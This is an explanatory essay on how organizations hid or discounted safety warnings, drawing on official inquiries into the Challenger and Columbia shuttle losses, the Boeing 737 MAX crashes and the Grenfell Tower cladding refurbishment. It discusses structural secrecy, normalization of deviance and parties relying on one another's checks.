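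Rubber springs back more slowly when it is cold. In tests that Thiokol reported in June 1985, a ring at 100°F (38°C) stayed in contact with metal plates as they moved apart. At 75°F (24°C) it lost contact for 2.4 seconds. At 50°F (10°C) it still had not regained contact after ten minutes, when the engineers stopped the test. The joints on Challenger were at about 31°F (−1°C) at launch. The Rogers Commission concluded that the seals failed in the joint between the two lowest segments of the right-hand booster.

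### Four levels of launch review

NASA prepared for each launch with a Flight Readiness Review, which began with the contractors and moved up through four numbered levels. At each step, managers certified to the level above that their part of the shuttle was ready. The Level I meeting took place about two weeks before launch. A Mission Management Team took over for the last 48 hours and asked everyone to report new problems. The Rogers Commission heard testimony from people at every level, who had known very different amounts about the O-rings on the eve of Challenger's launch.

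| Level | Who | What they knew about the O-rings |
|---|---|---|
| IV | Thiokol, the contractor | The history of damage, the cold tests and the engineers' objections to launching |
| III | Booster managers at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center in Alabama, including Lawrence Mulloy | The history of damage, and Thiokol's first recommendation not to launch |
| II | Arnold Aldrich, shuttle programme manager at Johnson Space Center in Texas | Brief notes that some rings had eroded and that this was acceptable |
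| I | Jesse Moore, head of space flight at headquarters in Washington | Similar notes; his headquarters had also received a detailed briefing in August 1985 |

At that briefing, managers from Thiokol and Marshall went through every known case of erosion, so headquarters was not entirely uninformed. In their charts, they called the lack of a good secondary seal in the field joint "most critical" but advised that it was safe to keep flying if workers followed certain precautions. The commission thought the erosion history alone should have led headquarters to demand a fix before the next flight. Aldrich complained that the briefing had bypassed his office, although the programme's documented reporting channels ran through it.

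### The warnings, 1977 to 1985

Marshall's engineers were the first to object. Leon Ray wrote in October 1977 that leaving the design unchanged was unacceptable, and he drafted two memos making the same objection, which his branch chief signed in 1978 and 1979. The Rogers Commission found no reply to either, and Thiokol apparently never received copies. Ray also visited two O-ring manufacturers, and staff at one thought the joint required more of the ring than it was designed to do. No record shows that anyone told Thiokol. Thiokol's engineers doubted the measurements of how far the joint opened. In August 1985 the two organizations were still planning a "referee" test to settle the question, and the test ended only after the accident.

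Neither organization had expected hot gas to touch the rings. After the second shuttle flight, in November 1981, inspectors found that gas had eroded a primary ring to a depth of 0.053 inches. Marshall did not enter this in its problem-tracking system, and the reviewers of the third flight did not discuss it. Damage to field joints was rare until February 1984, after which it occurred on more than half of the flights.

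A safety check was probably the cause. After assembling a joint, workers pumped air between the two rings to see whether they leaked. At low pressure the putty could hide a bad ring, so NASA and Thiokol raised the pressure. But the higher pressure blew holes in the putty, which gave hot gas a path to the rings. At the joint between the motor and its exhaust nozzle, the share of flights with damage rose from 12 per cent to 56 per cent and then to 88 per cent as the test pressure went up. Like the fire panel in the warehouse, the test served its purpose but made a different hazard worse.

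The January 1985 flight launched with its joints at 53°F (12°C), the coldest of any flight until then. Gas blew past the primary O-rings in two field joints and left jet-black soot in the grease behind them. Thiokol told Marshall that low temperature had made this more likely and that the next flight could behave the same way. The company called the condition undesirable but acceptable.

In June 1985 engineers in Utah took apart a nozzle joint from an April flight. The joint's primary ring had never sealed, and gas had eroded the ring by 0.171 inches, more than twice the predicted maximum of 0.070, and reached the secondary ring. In July, Mulloy put a launch constraint on the problem, a label for safety problems serious enough to justify not launching. He then waived it for each of the six flights before Challenger's last. He told the commission that the constraint obliged him to check at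 every review that the latest damage fell within past experience. NASA's rules required Marshall to report launch constraints to Level II, but Marshall did not report this one.

Roger Boisjoly, a seal specialist at Thiokol, warned his vice president in July 1985 that a failed field joint could cost lives, and asked for a dedicated team. Thiokol created one, but it struggled to get help from the rest of the company. In October, Robert Ebeling, a manager whose staff worked on the seals, began a progress report with the word "HELP!" He came to believe that Thiokol should ship no more motors until it had fixed the joint. He later told the commission that he had said so, but "not to the right people".

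Even the constraint was no longer being flagged when Challenger flew. In December 1985 Marshall asked Thiokol to clear long-open problems, and Thiokol proposed closing this one while its engineers were still looking for a solution. Brian Russell, the Thiokol manager who wrote the first request, told the commission he did it because someone had asked him to. Mulloy said he had rejected the proposal, but the staff who ran the tracking system marked the problem as closed on 23 January 1986, so nobody prompted the reviewers to raise it.

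### The night before the launch

On 27 January forecasters predicted that the temperature at the launch site would fall to around 20°F (−7°C) overnight. Ebeling called his colleagues together, and Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative at the launch site, arranged a teleconference with Marshall. During a preliminary call at 5.45 p.m., Judson Lovingood, the deputy manager of Marshall's shuttle office, understood Thiokol to want a delay. He advised his boss, Stanley Reinartz, to alert Aldrich at Level II. Reinartz thought Thiokol had only raised questions that needed an answer. He did not take the matter to Level II, and he told the Rogers Commission that this was his decision.

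The main call began at 8.45 p.m. Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice president for engineering, recommended against launching with the rings below 53°F, the limit of their experience. Mulloy argued that the data did not support this, objected to setting a new temperature limit on the eve of a launch, and remarked that it might keep the shuttle from flying until April. George Hardy, Marshall's deputy director of science and engineering, said that he was appalled by Thiokol's reasoning but would not recommend launching over the company's objection. At that point, Thiokol could still stop the launch by keeping to its recommendation.

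Thiokol's managers asked for five minutes off the line and took about thirty. Boisjoly and his colleague Arnold Thompson repeated their case with photographs and a sketch, and gave up when nobody seemed to be listening. Jerald Mason, the senior manager in the room, told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Mason, Lund and two other managers then made the decision without the engineers. When the call resumed, one of the four read a recommendation to launch. Reinartz asked whether anyone disagreed, and nobody spoke up, so Marshall's staff did not hear that several of Thiokol's engineers still objected.

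At about 11.30 p.m. Reinartz and Mulloy telephoned Aldrich. They discussed ice on the launch pad and the rough seas driving back the booster recovery ships, but did not mention the O-rings. Mulloy later said that the O-ring question belonged to Level III and that Level III had settled it. General Donald Kutyna, a member of the commission, said that if he had just argued with an aircraft maker for two hours over whether a wing would fall off, he would at least tell the pilot.

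The next morning Mulloy and Reinartz told William Lucas, the director of Marshall, that Thiokol had raised a concern and then resolved it. Lucas was not in the launch approval chain and did not pass this on. Moore, Aldrich and the launch director, Gene Thomas, testified that they had not known of the objections. Thomas added that if he had known, he would not have launched below 53°F.

### Structural secrecy

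The Rogers Commission wrote that nobody had deliberately deceived Moore, although he was "obviously misled". Vaughan's *System Effects* explains how that can happen through structural secrecy, the way an organization's structure, and its members' dependence on one another for information, hide the seriousness of a problem from the people responsible for oversight. She rejects the usual explanation, that individuals keep bad news from their bosses, because the damage to the rings came up in reviews for years. Four features of NASA's organization helped to hide how serious the damage was.

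Specialization was one reason the warnings did not reach the people deciding. No official could master every part of a shuttle, so senior managers and experts in other fields relied on the booster group for data and for a judgement of what the data meant. Michael Weeks, a headquarters official who approved flying with the joint in 1983, told the commission that he had relied on a committee's 1980 review and that people regarded the boosters as one of the least worrying parts of the programme. NASA's chief engineer, Milton Silveira, said he would have insisted on a redesign had he known that the joint lacked a dependable backup.

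Reports also became shorter as they moved up the hierarchy. On 12 February 1985 Marshall's shuttle managers received an 18-page analysis of the cold January flight, with temperature marked as a concern. Nine days later the Level I review received a single chart, which did not mention temperature and described the risk as acceptable partly because the joint had a second ring. The other route upwards had narrowed in 1983, when a rule change meant that project offices no longer had to report most safety problems to Level II. Johnson's director of safety had proposed the change to streamline the paperwork.

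Official categories made the joint problem look settled. NASA graded every component by the effect of its failure. Criticality 1 meant that a failure could destroy the shuttle and the part had no backup, while 1R meant that it had one. In December 1982 Marshall moved the field joint from 1R to 1, because tests had shown that the secondary ring might not seal once the gap had opened. Three months later NASA granted the joint the waiver that any Criticality 1 part needed to fly. Mulloy, Hardy and others still believed that the backup would work except in the worst combinations of measurements, but the official list did not include that qualification. Most of the problem reports still listed the joint as 1R, including one from five weeks after the accident. Marshall also did not class the erosion as an anomaly, and the programme sent only anomalies to Aldrich's office for formal resolution.

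Finally, the safety staff depended on the people they were supposed to check. Marshall's head of reliability and quality reported to the director whose engineers developed the hardware. The chief engineer's office in Washington was responsible for safety across NASA, but one member of its staff spent a quarter of his time on the shuttle, and another a tenth. Vaughan points out that internal safety offices could not run their own tests and heard about a problem only if the engineers had already defined it as serious. An outside advisory panel was more independent, but it visited too seldom to follow the details, and the commission found no sign that it had ever looked at the joint. Marshall's own safety office held the records of damage, but nobody had arranged the data properly. Its head said that the trend "just jumps off the page" once someone does. Nobody thought to invite a safety engineer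 to the teleconference.

Vaughan overstates her case when she writes that everyone at NASA knew about the erosion and its history. John Young, the chief astronaut, called the joint "the secret seal" and said nobody he knew had known about it. Her claim is much more accurate for the people who attended the launch reviews than for the whole agency. Structural secrecy also explains less about the 11.30 p.m. call, when Mulloy and Reinartz had the information and were speaking to the person who needed it. They chose not to tell him, although the label "Level III issue" gave them a reason that seemed proper to them.

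### Normalization of deviance

Vaughan uses the term "normalization of deviance" for the way NASA's staff, over several years, came to accept damage that the design did not allow. "Deviance" here means a departure from expected performance, not rule-breaking, and the people involved did not think they were doing anything unusual.

At each step, engineers had a calculation to justify flying. After the early damage, they worked out that a jet of gas could erode a field joint ring by at most 0.090 inches, and a laboratory test showed that a ring would still seal with 0.095 inches missing, so they recommended flying with some erosion. Later tests showed that a ring could seal with 0.125 inches missing, which made the margin look generous. When the nozzle ring lost 0.171 inches in 1985, they concluded that the ring had been faulty from the start and that a stronger leak test would catch the next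 one. They came to treat damage within the calculated limits as a sign that they understood the joint.

Vaughan describes three kinds of warning signal that were easy to discount, and the flight records contain examples of each. Mixed signals are bad flights followed by good ones. After January 1985, for example, no field joint showed any damage until October. Weak signals are events that seem isolated, such as that January's cold, which Thiokol called the worst temperature change in Florida's history. Routine signals come so often that people stop paying attention to them. In 1985, almost every flight came back with damage to a nozzle joint.

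The Rogers Commission also saw this pattern, and one of its members, the physicist Richard Feynman, compared it to Russian roulette, in which a player who survives one shot comes to believe the next is less risky. The commission attributed the pattern mainly to poor judgement by managers, whereas Vaughan sees it as the normal behaviour of a group that followed its procedures and trusted the results.

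### Schedule pressure or gradual acceptance?

The Rogers Commission put great weight on the launch schedule. NASA flew nine missions in 1985, planned 15 for 1986 and hoped for 24 a year by 1990, but its staff, spare parts and training simulators could not support even the 1986 plan. The readiness review for Challenger took place while the previous shuttle was still in orbit, so reviewers could not consider the field joint erosion that inspectors found after it landed. The commission questioned everyone involved about rumours that outsiders had pressed NASA to launch, but it found no evidence of this, and the pressure it described came from inside the programme.

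The engineers' testimony is the best evidence for this reading. Boisjoly said that a launch review normally required people to prove that it was safe to fly, but on 27 January they had to prove that it was unsafe. Lund, who gave way, said he realised only days later that he had been looking for proof that the motor would fail, which nobody could have given him. The commission concluded that Thiokol's managers had changed their position at Marshall's urging to accommodate a major customer. *Power to Explore*, a history of Marshall, summarises the broader charge that managers knew, or should have known, that the joints were hazardous and failed to tell senior officials.

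Vaughan, in *Rational Choice, Situated Action, and the Social Control of Organizations* (1998), disputes the popular version of this account, in which managers are "amoral calculators" who weigh the cost of a delay against the chance of a disaster and gamble. The evidence from before 1986 mostly supports her. Thiokol's engineers had repeatedly helped to justify flying, and Boisjoly told the commission that tests of the first 170 milliseconds after ignition had made him comfortable with flying in normal conditions. After the cold flight of January 1985, Mulloy sent an urgent order for a full account of every case of erosion, which does not fit well with a cover-up. NASA also stopped flights for faults it saw as clear threats, such as a cracked fuel duct in a main engine, so the schedule did not override everything.

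Even on the last evening, the managers had technical reasons for doubt. Gas had passed a primary ring on a flight at 75°F as well as on the one at 53°F, and Boisjoly admitted that he could not put a number on his concern. The people on the call saw no pattern because they compared the temperatures only of flights that had suffered damage. They would have seen one if they had included the undamaged flights. Of the 20 flights at 66°F or above, three had heat damage in a field joint, while all four flights at 63°F or below had it. If temperature had made no difference, there would have been only about one chance in 300 that all four of the coldest flights would be among the seven damaged ones. That figure slightly overstates the evidence, because the dividing line was chosen in hindsight. But the comparison required no courage or seniority, so anyone at Thiokol or Marshall could have made it.

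The commission's account of the night before the launch is more convincing than Vaughan's. A contractor's recommendation not to launch was a strong and unusual warning, and the people who heard it knew that. Vaughan claims that staff felt safe because they had followed all the rules, but the rules required Marshall to report the launch constraint upwards, and it did not. Years of accepting O-ring erosion explain why Mulloy and Hardy found the warning so unconvincing, but not why Thiokol had to prove that the joint would fail, or why Aldrich heard about the recovery ships but not the O-rings.

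The testimony does not establish how much the pressure affected each person. Lund said Marshall's criticism made him wonder what he had missed, whereas Mason said it made little difference. Both men testified after seven astronauts had died, and each had reasons to remember the evening in a particular way.

### Columbia and the repair

After Challenger, NASA replaced managers and tightened procedures, which should have worked if the trouble lay mainly there. Vaughan recounts that it moved or retired the managers who had made the flawed decisions, admitted working engineers to every level of the readiness review, brought astronauts into management and began to track all anomalies over time. The commission had also asked for a safety office at headquarters with its own money and direct authority over safety staff throughout the agency. NASA created the office without giving it that authority.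 Safety staff at each center still reported to the center's director, and the programmes they oversaw still paid for their work.

The shuttle then flew 87 times without losing a crew. On 16 January 2003, about 82 seconds after Columbia's launch, a piece of insulating foam the size of a small suitcase broke off the external fuel tank and hit the left wing. The designers had not meant the tank to shed foam, just as they had not meant hot gas to touch the O-rings. But foam had come off on many flights, and those shuttles had all landed safely. In October 2002 a large piece had come off the same part of the tank. Managers did not class that as an in-flight anomaly, and the next shuttle flew on schedule.

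Analysts noticed the strike on film the next day, but no camera had a clear view of the point of impact. Over the following days, people in three parts of the shuttle organization separately asked for pictures of the wing from military satellites or telescopes. Nobody brought the three requests together. Linda Ham, who chaired the Mission Management Team, asked other managers whether anyone had a formal requirement for the pictures. None did, and she had the request to the Defense Department withdrawn. She did not consult the engineers assessing the damage, who had sent their request through a different department. Those engineers then learned they had to show a "mandatory" need for the pictures, which was difficult without first seeing the wing. One wrote a strong e-mail of protest but did not send it.

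Vaughan's *NASA Revisited* describes how, when Columbia returned to the atmosphere on 1 February, very hot gas entered the left wing and melted its aluminium structure. The shuttle broke up, and all seven astronauts died. Without pictures, nobody had tried to repair the shuttle in orbit or rescue the crew with another shuttle. Pictures might not have saved them, since either attempt would have been risky and would have needed a quick start.

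The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that NASA's safety staff had been mostly silent. NASA had told the board that any employee could stop an operation at the first glimmer of a problem, but the board found that the shuttle's safety staff lacked the resources, independence and authority to do much of this. They often accepted critical risks without evidence, even when they had the tools to examine them. Challenger's Mission Management Team had no safety officers at its meetings. Columbia's did, but they still lacked independence and did not press the engineers' questions.

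Columbia is therefore strong evidence against the idea that Challenger was a failure of particular managers, since different managers accepted a different defect in much the same way 17 years later. It is weaker evidence against the Rogers Commission's recommendations as a whole, because NASA never fully carried out the one on independent safety staff. The Columbia board's findings are not independent support for Vaughan's theory, because she worked on the board's staff and it used her study of Challenger to compare the two accidents. Vaughan also blames Congress and the White House, whose budget decisions undid some of the changes NASA had made after 1986.

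The board recommended an independent engineering authority to control technical standards and any waivers from them, with no responsibility for schedule or cost. It also repeated the 1986 advice that headquarters should fund and manage the safety staff directly. Independence alone would not have been enough, because the advisory panel of the 1980s was independent and did not know about the joint. The Engineering and Safety Center that NASA set up in 2003 could examine problems across the agency and run its own tests, which the safety offices of 1986 could not do. The shuttle made 22 more flights without a disaster before it retired in 2011. This is encouraging but weak evidence that the changes made it safer, because even if the risk had stayed at two losses in 113 flights, the chance of 22 safe flights would have been about two in three.

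## The Boeing 737 MAX: safety assessments built on untested assumptions

Two nearly new Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed within five months, killing all 346 people on board. Lion Air Flight 610 crashed off Indonesia on 29 October 2018, and Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed near Addis Ababa on 10 March 2019. On each flight, a faulty sensor caused software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to push the nose down repeatedly. Boeing's safety analysts had considered such a malfunction and expected pilots to correct it within seconds. But when airlines began flying the MAX in 2017, most of its pilots did not know MCAS existed.

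Most of the evidence comes from three official investigations. The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) examines how the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approved the flight controls. The review team included specialists from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB)'s *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) examines Boeing's hazard analysis. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) is the most critical of the three. Staff of the committee's Democratic majority wrote it, drawing on about 600,000 pages of records.

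### Why Boeing added MCAS

In 2011 Boeing was losing ground to a new fuel-saving Airbus, so it decided to put bigger, more efficient engines on the 737 instead of designing a new aircraft. The 737 dates from the 1960s and sits low to the ground. The engines on the previous model had only 17 inches (43 cm) of clearance, so Boeing had to mount the new ones further forward and higher. This changed how the aircraft behaved at a high angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If that angle becomes too large, the wing loses lift and the aircraft stalls. In steep, fast test turns, pilots felt the control column slacken as they pulled it back, but FAA rules require the force to change smoothly.

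Boeing first tried small metal vanes on the wings, which did not solve the problem, and then turned to software called MCAS. It moved the horizontal stabilizer, the adjustable tail surface that tilts the nose up or down. MCAS acted only when the pilots were flying by hand with the wing flaps retracted and a fuselage sensor reported a high angle of attack. The aircraft had two of these sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time. Pilots could stop or reverse the movement with switches on the control wheel, but if the sensor still reported a high angle five seconds after they released the switches, MCAS moved the stabilizer again.

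The FAA's *737 Technical Advisory Board Final Report* (2022) describes MCAS as a way to keep the MAX's handling consistent with earlier 737s. The Joint Authorities Technical Review gives the more pressing reason that the aircraft might not have met the FAA's handling rules at high speed without MCAS.

### The change of March 2016

As first designed, MCAS worked only at high speed, like a similar function on a Boeing military tanker. Flight tests then showed that the MAX also handled unacceptably near a stall at low speed. On 30 March 2016 the programme's general manager and its chief project engineer approved a redesign that extended MCAS to low speeds and let it move the stabilizer further. The stabilizer has to move more at low speed to have the same effect, because air flows over the tail more slowly.

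MCAS moved the stabilizer at 0.27 degrees per second. Its first movement lasted ten seconds on the Lion Air flight and nine on the Ethiopian one, so the stabilizer moved roughly two and a half degrees each time. The chief project engineer later told the House committee's staff that he had approved the design without knowing that MCAS relied on one sensor or that it could activate repeatedly.

The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that the safety assessment stopped at Revision C of Boeing's MCAS requirements, which covered only high speeds. Revision D added low speeds, and the FAA certified the aircraft in March 2017 with Revision E. The reviewers found no documented safety analysis of either later version. Boeing's analysts had decided that high speed was the critical case, so they saw no need to update the assessment. According to the NTSB, pilots re-evaluated the hazard in a simulator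 after the change and kept the same rating. Both accounts can be true, but people who relied on the written assessment could not have learned from it that MCAS had changed.

Hours after the managers approved the redesign, Boeing asked the FAA to let it remove MCAS from the pilots' operating manual, saying that MCAS operated only "WAY outside of the normal operating envelope". The FAA officials who agreed did not learn of the redesign until after the Lion Air crash. The House committee's staff could not establish whether Boeing had coordinated the approval and the request.

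Removing MCAS from the manual also affected training, because the FAA board that set the training requirements never had a full picture of the system. Boeing wanted pilots of the previous 737 to switch to the MAX after a short course on a computer, with no simulator session. FAA staff had worried that many small differences between the models might together require more training. Boeing replied that the guidance did not require anyone to consider the combined effect of the differences, and the FAA accepted this in January 2016.

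### Four seconds

FAA guidance tells test pilots who deliberately trigger a fault to wait before correcting it, typically one second to notice the fault and three more to react. The delay limits the advantage they get from knowing the fault is coming. Boeing used the same four seconds to predict how airline pilots would behave. In that time MCAS would move the stabilizer by a little over one degree, which Boeing thought a pilot could easily overcome.

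The Joint Authorities Technical Review found no study that supported the figure. The three-second part dates back to at least 1968, when crews watched their autopilots more closely. A NASA study of working airline pilots found that they took much longer, even when they expected the event. The rules did not help expose the problem, because a manufacturer had to justify its assumption only if it allowed pilots less than one second to notice a fault.

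Boeing's hazard rating depended on this quick response. Boeing rated an unwanted MCAS movement in normal flight as "major", a category for faults that reduce control or add to the crew's workload. The two higher ratings, "hazardous" and "catastrophic", would have required stronger protection. MCAS did not compare its two sensors, and it had no cap on its total movement. Boeing also concluded that repeated activations were no worse than one, because it assumed the crew would fully correct each before the next began.

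Boeing's pilots tested their response in a simulator by making the stabilizer move as MCAS would, but they did not simulate the sensor fault that could cause this movement. A falsely high reading from that sensor also sets off the stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall, and alerts that the captain's and first officer's airspeed and altitude readings disagree. The test pilots therefore had one problem to recognise, while airline pilots would have to work out which of several simultaneous problems mattered most. The NTSB concluded that Boeing had not adequately considered how these alerts might affect pilots' responses.

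Another analysis could have revealed the danger. Boeing's engineers had studied what would happen if one angle-of-attack sensor failed completely while the other gave a false reading. They had already rated this combination as catastrophic, so they did not revisit the analysis after adding MCAS. They never examined what a single false reading would do. The FAA's process for updated aircraft did not prompt them to, because it focused on the parts a company had changed and any parts affected by the change. The sensors were unchanged from the previous model and MCAS did not affect them, so the process did not cover their effect on MCAS.

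Boeing also had evidence against its assumption. In 2012, before the low-speed version of MCAS existed, a test pilot in a simulator took more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted activation of the system. The pilot rated the outcome catastrophic because the aircraft had gained too much speed to recover. No rule required Boeing to disclose this result, and the House committee's staff found that it never told the FAA, its customers or their pilots about it.

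### The Boeing employees who acted for the regulator

US law allows the FAA to delegate parts of its certification work to qualified people outside the agency, including a manufacturer's own employees. Most aviation authorities do something similar because they could not hire enough specialists to check everything themselves. At Boeing, these employees are called authorised representatives. Boeing pays them, but they are supposed to put the FAA's interests first when checking a design on its behalf.

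About 1,500 people worked in Boeing's delegated organization, while the FAA office that oversaw it had 45 staff, 24 of them engineers. The FAA initially delegated acceptance of about 40 per cent of the MAX's certification plans and delegated more as the project went on. At first it kept responsibility for the safety documents related to MCAS, but it later delegated these too. The Joint Authorities Technical Review objected that the FAA knew too little about MCAS to judge independently whether Boeing's checks were adequate, though it did not think extensive delegation was unsafe in itself.

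Several authorised representatives knew about problems that the FAA did not know about. In 2013 Boeing employees proposed describing MCAS to outsiders as an addition to the existing speed trim system, which also adjusted the stabilizer automatically. They recorded in their minutes that if they emphasised MCAS as a new function, "there may be a greater certification and training impact". An authorised representative agreed to the plan. In 2015 a representative asked whether MCAS was vulnerable to a single sensor failing, and in 2016 one raised concerns about whether pilots could handle repeated activations. Colleagues dismissed some of these concerns and did not investigate others thoroughly, and nobody reported them to the FAA.

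The House committee's staff found that this did not always break the rules. Boeing's procedures told representatives to try to solve problems inside the company before going to the FAA. In a 2016 internal survey, 39 per cent of the representatives who replied said they perceived undue pressure, and 29 per cent worried about the consequences of reporting it.

Boeing denies that it hid MCAS. It told the committee in September 2020 that its employees had repeatedly disclosed the system by name to the FAA, foreign regulators and customers, and had described it as new. The Joint Authorities Technical Review partly supports this, finding that the FAA was "not completely unaware" of MCAS. But Boeing documented MCAS in pieces, often as revisions to paperwork for the previous 737, and different FAA groups received different pieces. Structural secrecy describes well how scattering the information hid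 the risk, but the 2013 plan was a deliberate choice about what to emphasise.

The reviewers thought that with fuller information, FAA engineers would probably have seen that MCAS used the stabilizer in a new way and demanded a special study. The reviewers believed the study would probably have shown that the stabilizer could overpower the elevator, the smaller tail surface that pilots move with the control column.

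### Three flights

The fault first appeared on a Lion Air flight that landed safely. On 28 October 2018 a mechanic in Denpasar replaced the aircraft's left angle-of-attack sensor with a refurbished one that read about 20 degrees too high. On the next flight, to Jakarta, the stick shaker vibrated throughout and MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down. An off-duty pilot in the cockpit realised what was happening and helped the crew. The captain used two switches to cut electric power to the stabilizer, restored it, saw the problem return and cut it again. The crew adjusted the stabilizer with a hand wheel for the rest of the flight.

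The captain reported the speed and altitude warnings in the maintenance log but did not mention the stick shaker or the switches. The crew of Flight 610 the next morning therefore did not know how the previous crew had saved the plane.

When the pilots retracted the flaps, MCAS pushed the nose down for ten seconds. They corrected it, MCAS activated again, and they corrected it again. They then extended the flaps for almost two minutes, which stopped MCAS because it worked only with the flaps retracted. A crew that knew this could have left the flaps extended, but these pilots retracted them, and MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times over the next six minutes. The pilots countered almost every movement but did not fully correct the last few, and the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea with 189 people on board.

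On 7 November the FAA ordered airlines to tell pilots how to respond to a false sensor reading. Pilots were to follow the existing procedure for a runaway stabilizer and leave the power switches off for the rest of the flight. The order did not mention MCAS, but Boeing named it in a message to airlines three days later.

In March 2019 the left angle-of-attack sensor on Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 suddenly read 59 degrees higher than the right one. After MCAS moved the stabilizer twice, the crew cut power to the stabilizer motor, as the procedure required. But they had not fully reversed MCAS's movements first, so they had to keep pulling hard on the column. They could now move the stabilizer only with a hand wheel, which becomes harder to turn as speed increases. Flight data suggest that the crew later restored the power. About half a minute before the crash they made two brief nose-up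 adjustments, and five seconds later MCAS pushed the nose down again.

The NTSB found that none of the three crews responded as Boeing had assumed, including the one that landed safely.

### The pilots and mechanics

Critics of the two airlines have argued, with some support, that better maintenance and more skilled crews would have prevented the crashes. The European Union banned Lion Air from its airports from 2007 to 2016. Indonesian investigators rejected photographs that a mechanic offered as evidence of the sensor repair, because they showed a different aircraft. The FAA later revoked the certificate of the Florida company that had rebuilt the sensor. A working sensor or a complete log entry might well have saved Flight 610, and the crew of the flight before it survived the same fault.

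The House committee's staff took these concerns seriously but did not think the pilots were novices. Both captains and the Lion Air first officer had flown 737s for more than 4,000 hours each, but the Ethiopian first officer had flown them for 207. The NTSB said it had left the analysis of the pilots' actions to the countries investigating the crashes, and the Joint Authorities Technical Review, which had no maintenance experts, made no judgement on maintenance.

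Even if the critics are right about the crews, Boeing's hazard rating was wrong. Boeing rated the fault "major" on the assumption that ordinary airline pilots would cope, so if only exceptional pilots could, the fault was worse than "major". Boeing also assumed that MAX pilots would have experience on the previous 737, though it sold the MAX to airlines that had never operated a 737. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, NTSB chairman Robert Sumwalt told reporters that there was a gap between the assumptions used to certify the MAX and what the crews faced.

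### Relying on another group's layer of protection

The MAX illustrates a general problem. Group A has to show that its system is safe but cannot cheaply eliminate a fault, so it argues that group B will catch the fault before it does harm. The rate of disasters is then the rate of the fault multiplied by the chance that group B misses it. If group A assumes that this chance is close to zero, even a fairly common fault looks acceptable, and group A has little reason to prevent it, for example by adding a second sensor. On the MAX, two of the three crews that faced the fault lost their aircraft. Three flights are too few to estimate the chance, but two losses would be very unlikely if it were near zero.

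One group can reasonably rely on another. Every airliner depends on its pilots to handle some failures, and designing out every fault would be impossibly expensive. But group A's argument holds only if group B can do what it assumes under realistic conditions, and Boeing had tested pilots without the alerts that would accompany the fault. Pilots could not object because they did not know that the design of MCAS relied on them. They already had a procedure for a runaway stabilizer, which Boeing could argue was all they needed. But a runaway stabilizer normally keeps moving, whereas MCAS stopped and started again, and the Indonesian investigators noted that a crew unaware of MCAS might mistake it for the ordinary speed trim system.

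Responsibility for the four-second figure was also unclear. The FAA had published it as guidance for test pilots. Boeing applied it to airline pilots, and the FAA then accepted Boeing's assessment. Each could treat the other's use of the number as a reason to trust it.

In 2002, a joint study by the FAA and the industry warned that the methods for predicting how pilots would respond to failures needed improvement. In 2019, the NTSB recommended that the FAA develop such methods and require manufacturers to consider every alert that a fault could trigger. Boeing has agreed to put more information in pilots' manuals. The Ethiopian crash suggests that information alone would not have been enough, since by then Boeing had told airlines about MCAS and the crew used the power switches. But the crew still needed to turn the hand wheel, and Boeing's engineering simulator did not reproduce the force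 this took.

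## Grenfell Tower: several firms, each relying on another to check

Boeing relied on one other group, the pilots, to catch a fault before it did harm, but in the refurbishment of Grenfell Tower, a chain of firms and public bodies relied on one another to make sure that the new outer walls would resist fire. The tower was a 24-storey block of council-owned flats in west London. Shortly before 1 a.m. on 14 June 2017, a fire started in a fourth-floor kitchen and spread to the cladding outside the window. It reached the roof about half an hour after the first emergency call and killed 72 people.

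*The refurbishment of Grenfell Tower* (2024), one volume of the Grenfell Tower Inquiry's final report, covers the building work from 2012 to 2016. The Inquiry concluded that all the deaths were avoidable.

### The new walls

Builders fixed insulation boards to the tower's concrete and hung panels in front of them to keep off the rain. The panels were aluminium composite material (ACM), two thin sheets of aluminium with a core of polyethylene, a plastic that melts and burns. According to the Grenfell Tower Inquiry, the main reason the fire spread so fast was the choice of these panels in "cassette" form, folded into shallow trays. The insulation boards, made by Celotex and Kingspan, also contributed.

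The law required, in general terms, that outer walls "adequately resist the spread of fire". Official guidance, Approved Document B, described two ways to achieve this. A designer could check the wall component by component, or rely on a full-scale fire test of the whole cladding system. For buildings over 18 metres, the component route limited how readily the panels' outer surface could burn and required insulation of "limited combustibility". In the inquiry's reading, no part of this route covered the plastic inside a panel. Beryl Menzies, an expert on building control, read the guidance more strictly, as a limit on every material in the wall.

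If the inquiry is right, a designer could check every item on the component route and still miss the most dangerous material in the wall. A full-scale test would very probably have shown the danger, because it burns the parts together. But the guidance does not excuse the project, because following it never guaranteed compliance with the law, and neither insulation product met the guidance. Most of the witnesses who testified about the design thought the project had taken the component route or did not know which route it had taken.

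### What each party left to the others

The client was the Kensington and Chelsea Tenant Management Organisation (TMO), which managed the council's housing. In 2012 it appointed the architects Studio E without a competition, although, according to Building Design, the practice had never refurbished or clad a high-rise residential building. Studio E specified zinc panels. According to Dezeen's *Grenfell Tower*, the TMO later replaced them with ACM to save money.

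In 2014 the TMO hired Rydon as main contractor under a design-and-build contract, in which the contractor takes on both design and construction. The TMO also transferred Studio E's appointment to Rydon, a step called novation. Rydon in turn hired a specialist, Harley, to design and install the cladding. The contracts therefore made Harley responsible to Rydon for the cladding, and Rydon responsible to the TMO for the whole project.

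Studio E told the inquiry that its role was to guide the building's appearance and that other parties were responsible for fire safety and compliance. It also argued that an architect's job is different under design and build, and that its duties had been unclear both before and after the transfer. Hyett, the inquiry's expert on architecture, examined these arguments in *Supplemental Report*. In *Failures in Quality Control*, he points out that Studio E's terms of appointment set out the scope of its work under both employers. Before the transfer, the terms also tied its standards to the working guides of the architects' professional institute. The inquiry rejected Studio E's defence and held that the firm should have recognised the danger of ACM and warned the TMO.

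Harley was the specialist, but the inquiry found that it had expected others, and ultimately the council's building control officers, to make sure the design was safe. Rydon had not made clear to its subcontractors and consultants who was responsible for what. The Construction Index's *Grenfell conclusions* quotes the inquiry's chairman, Sir Martin Moore-Bick, as saying that neither company knew the properties of the materials.

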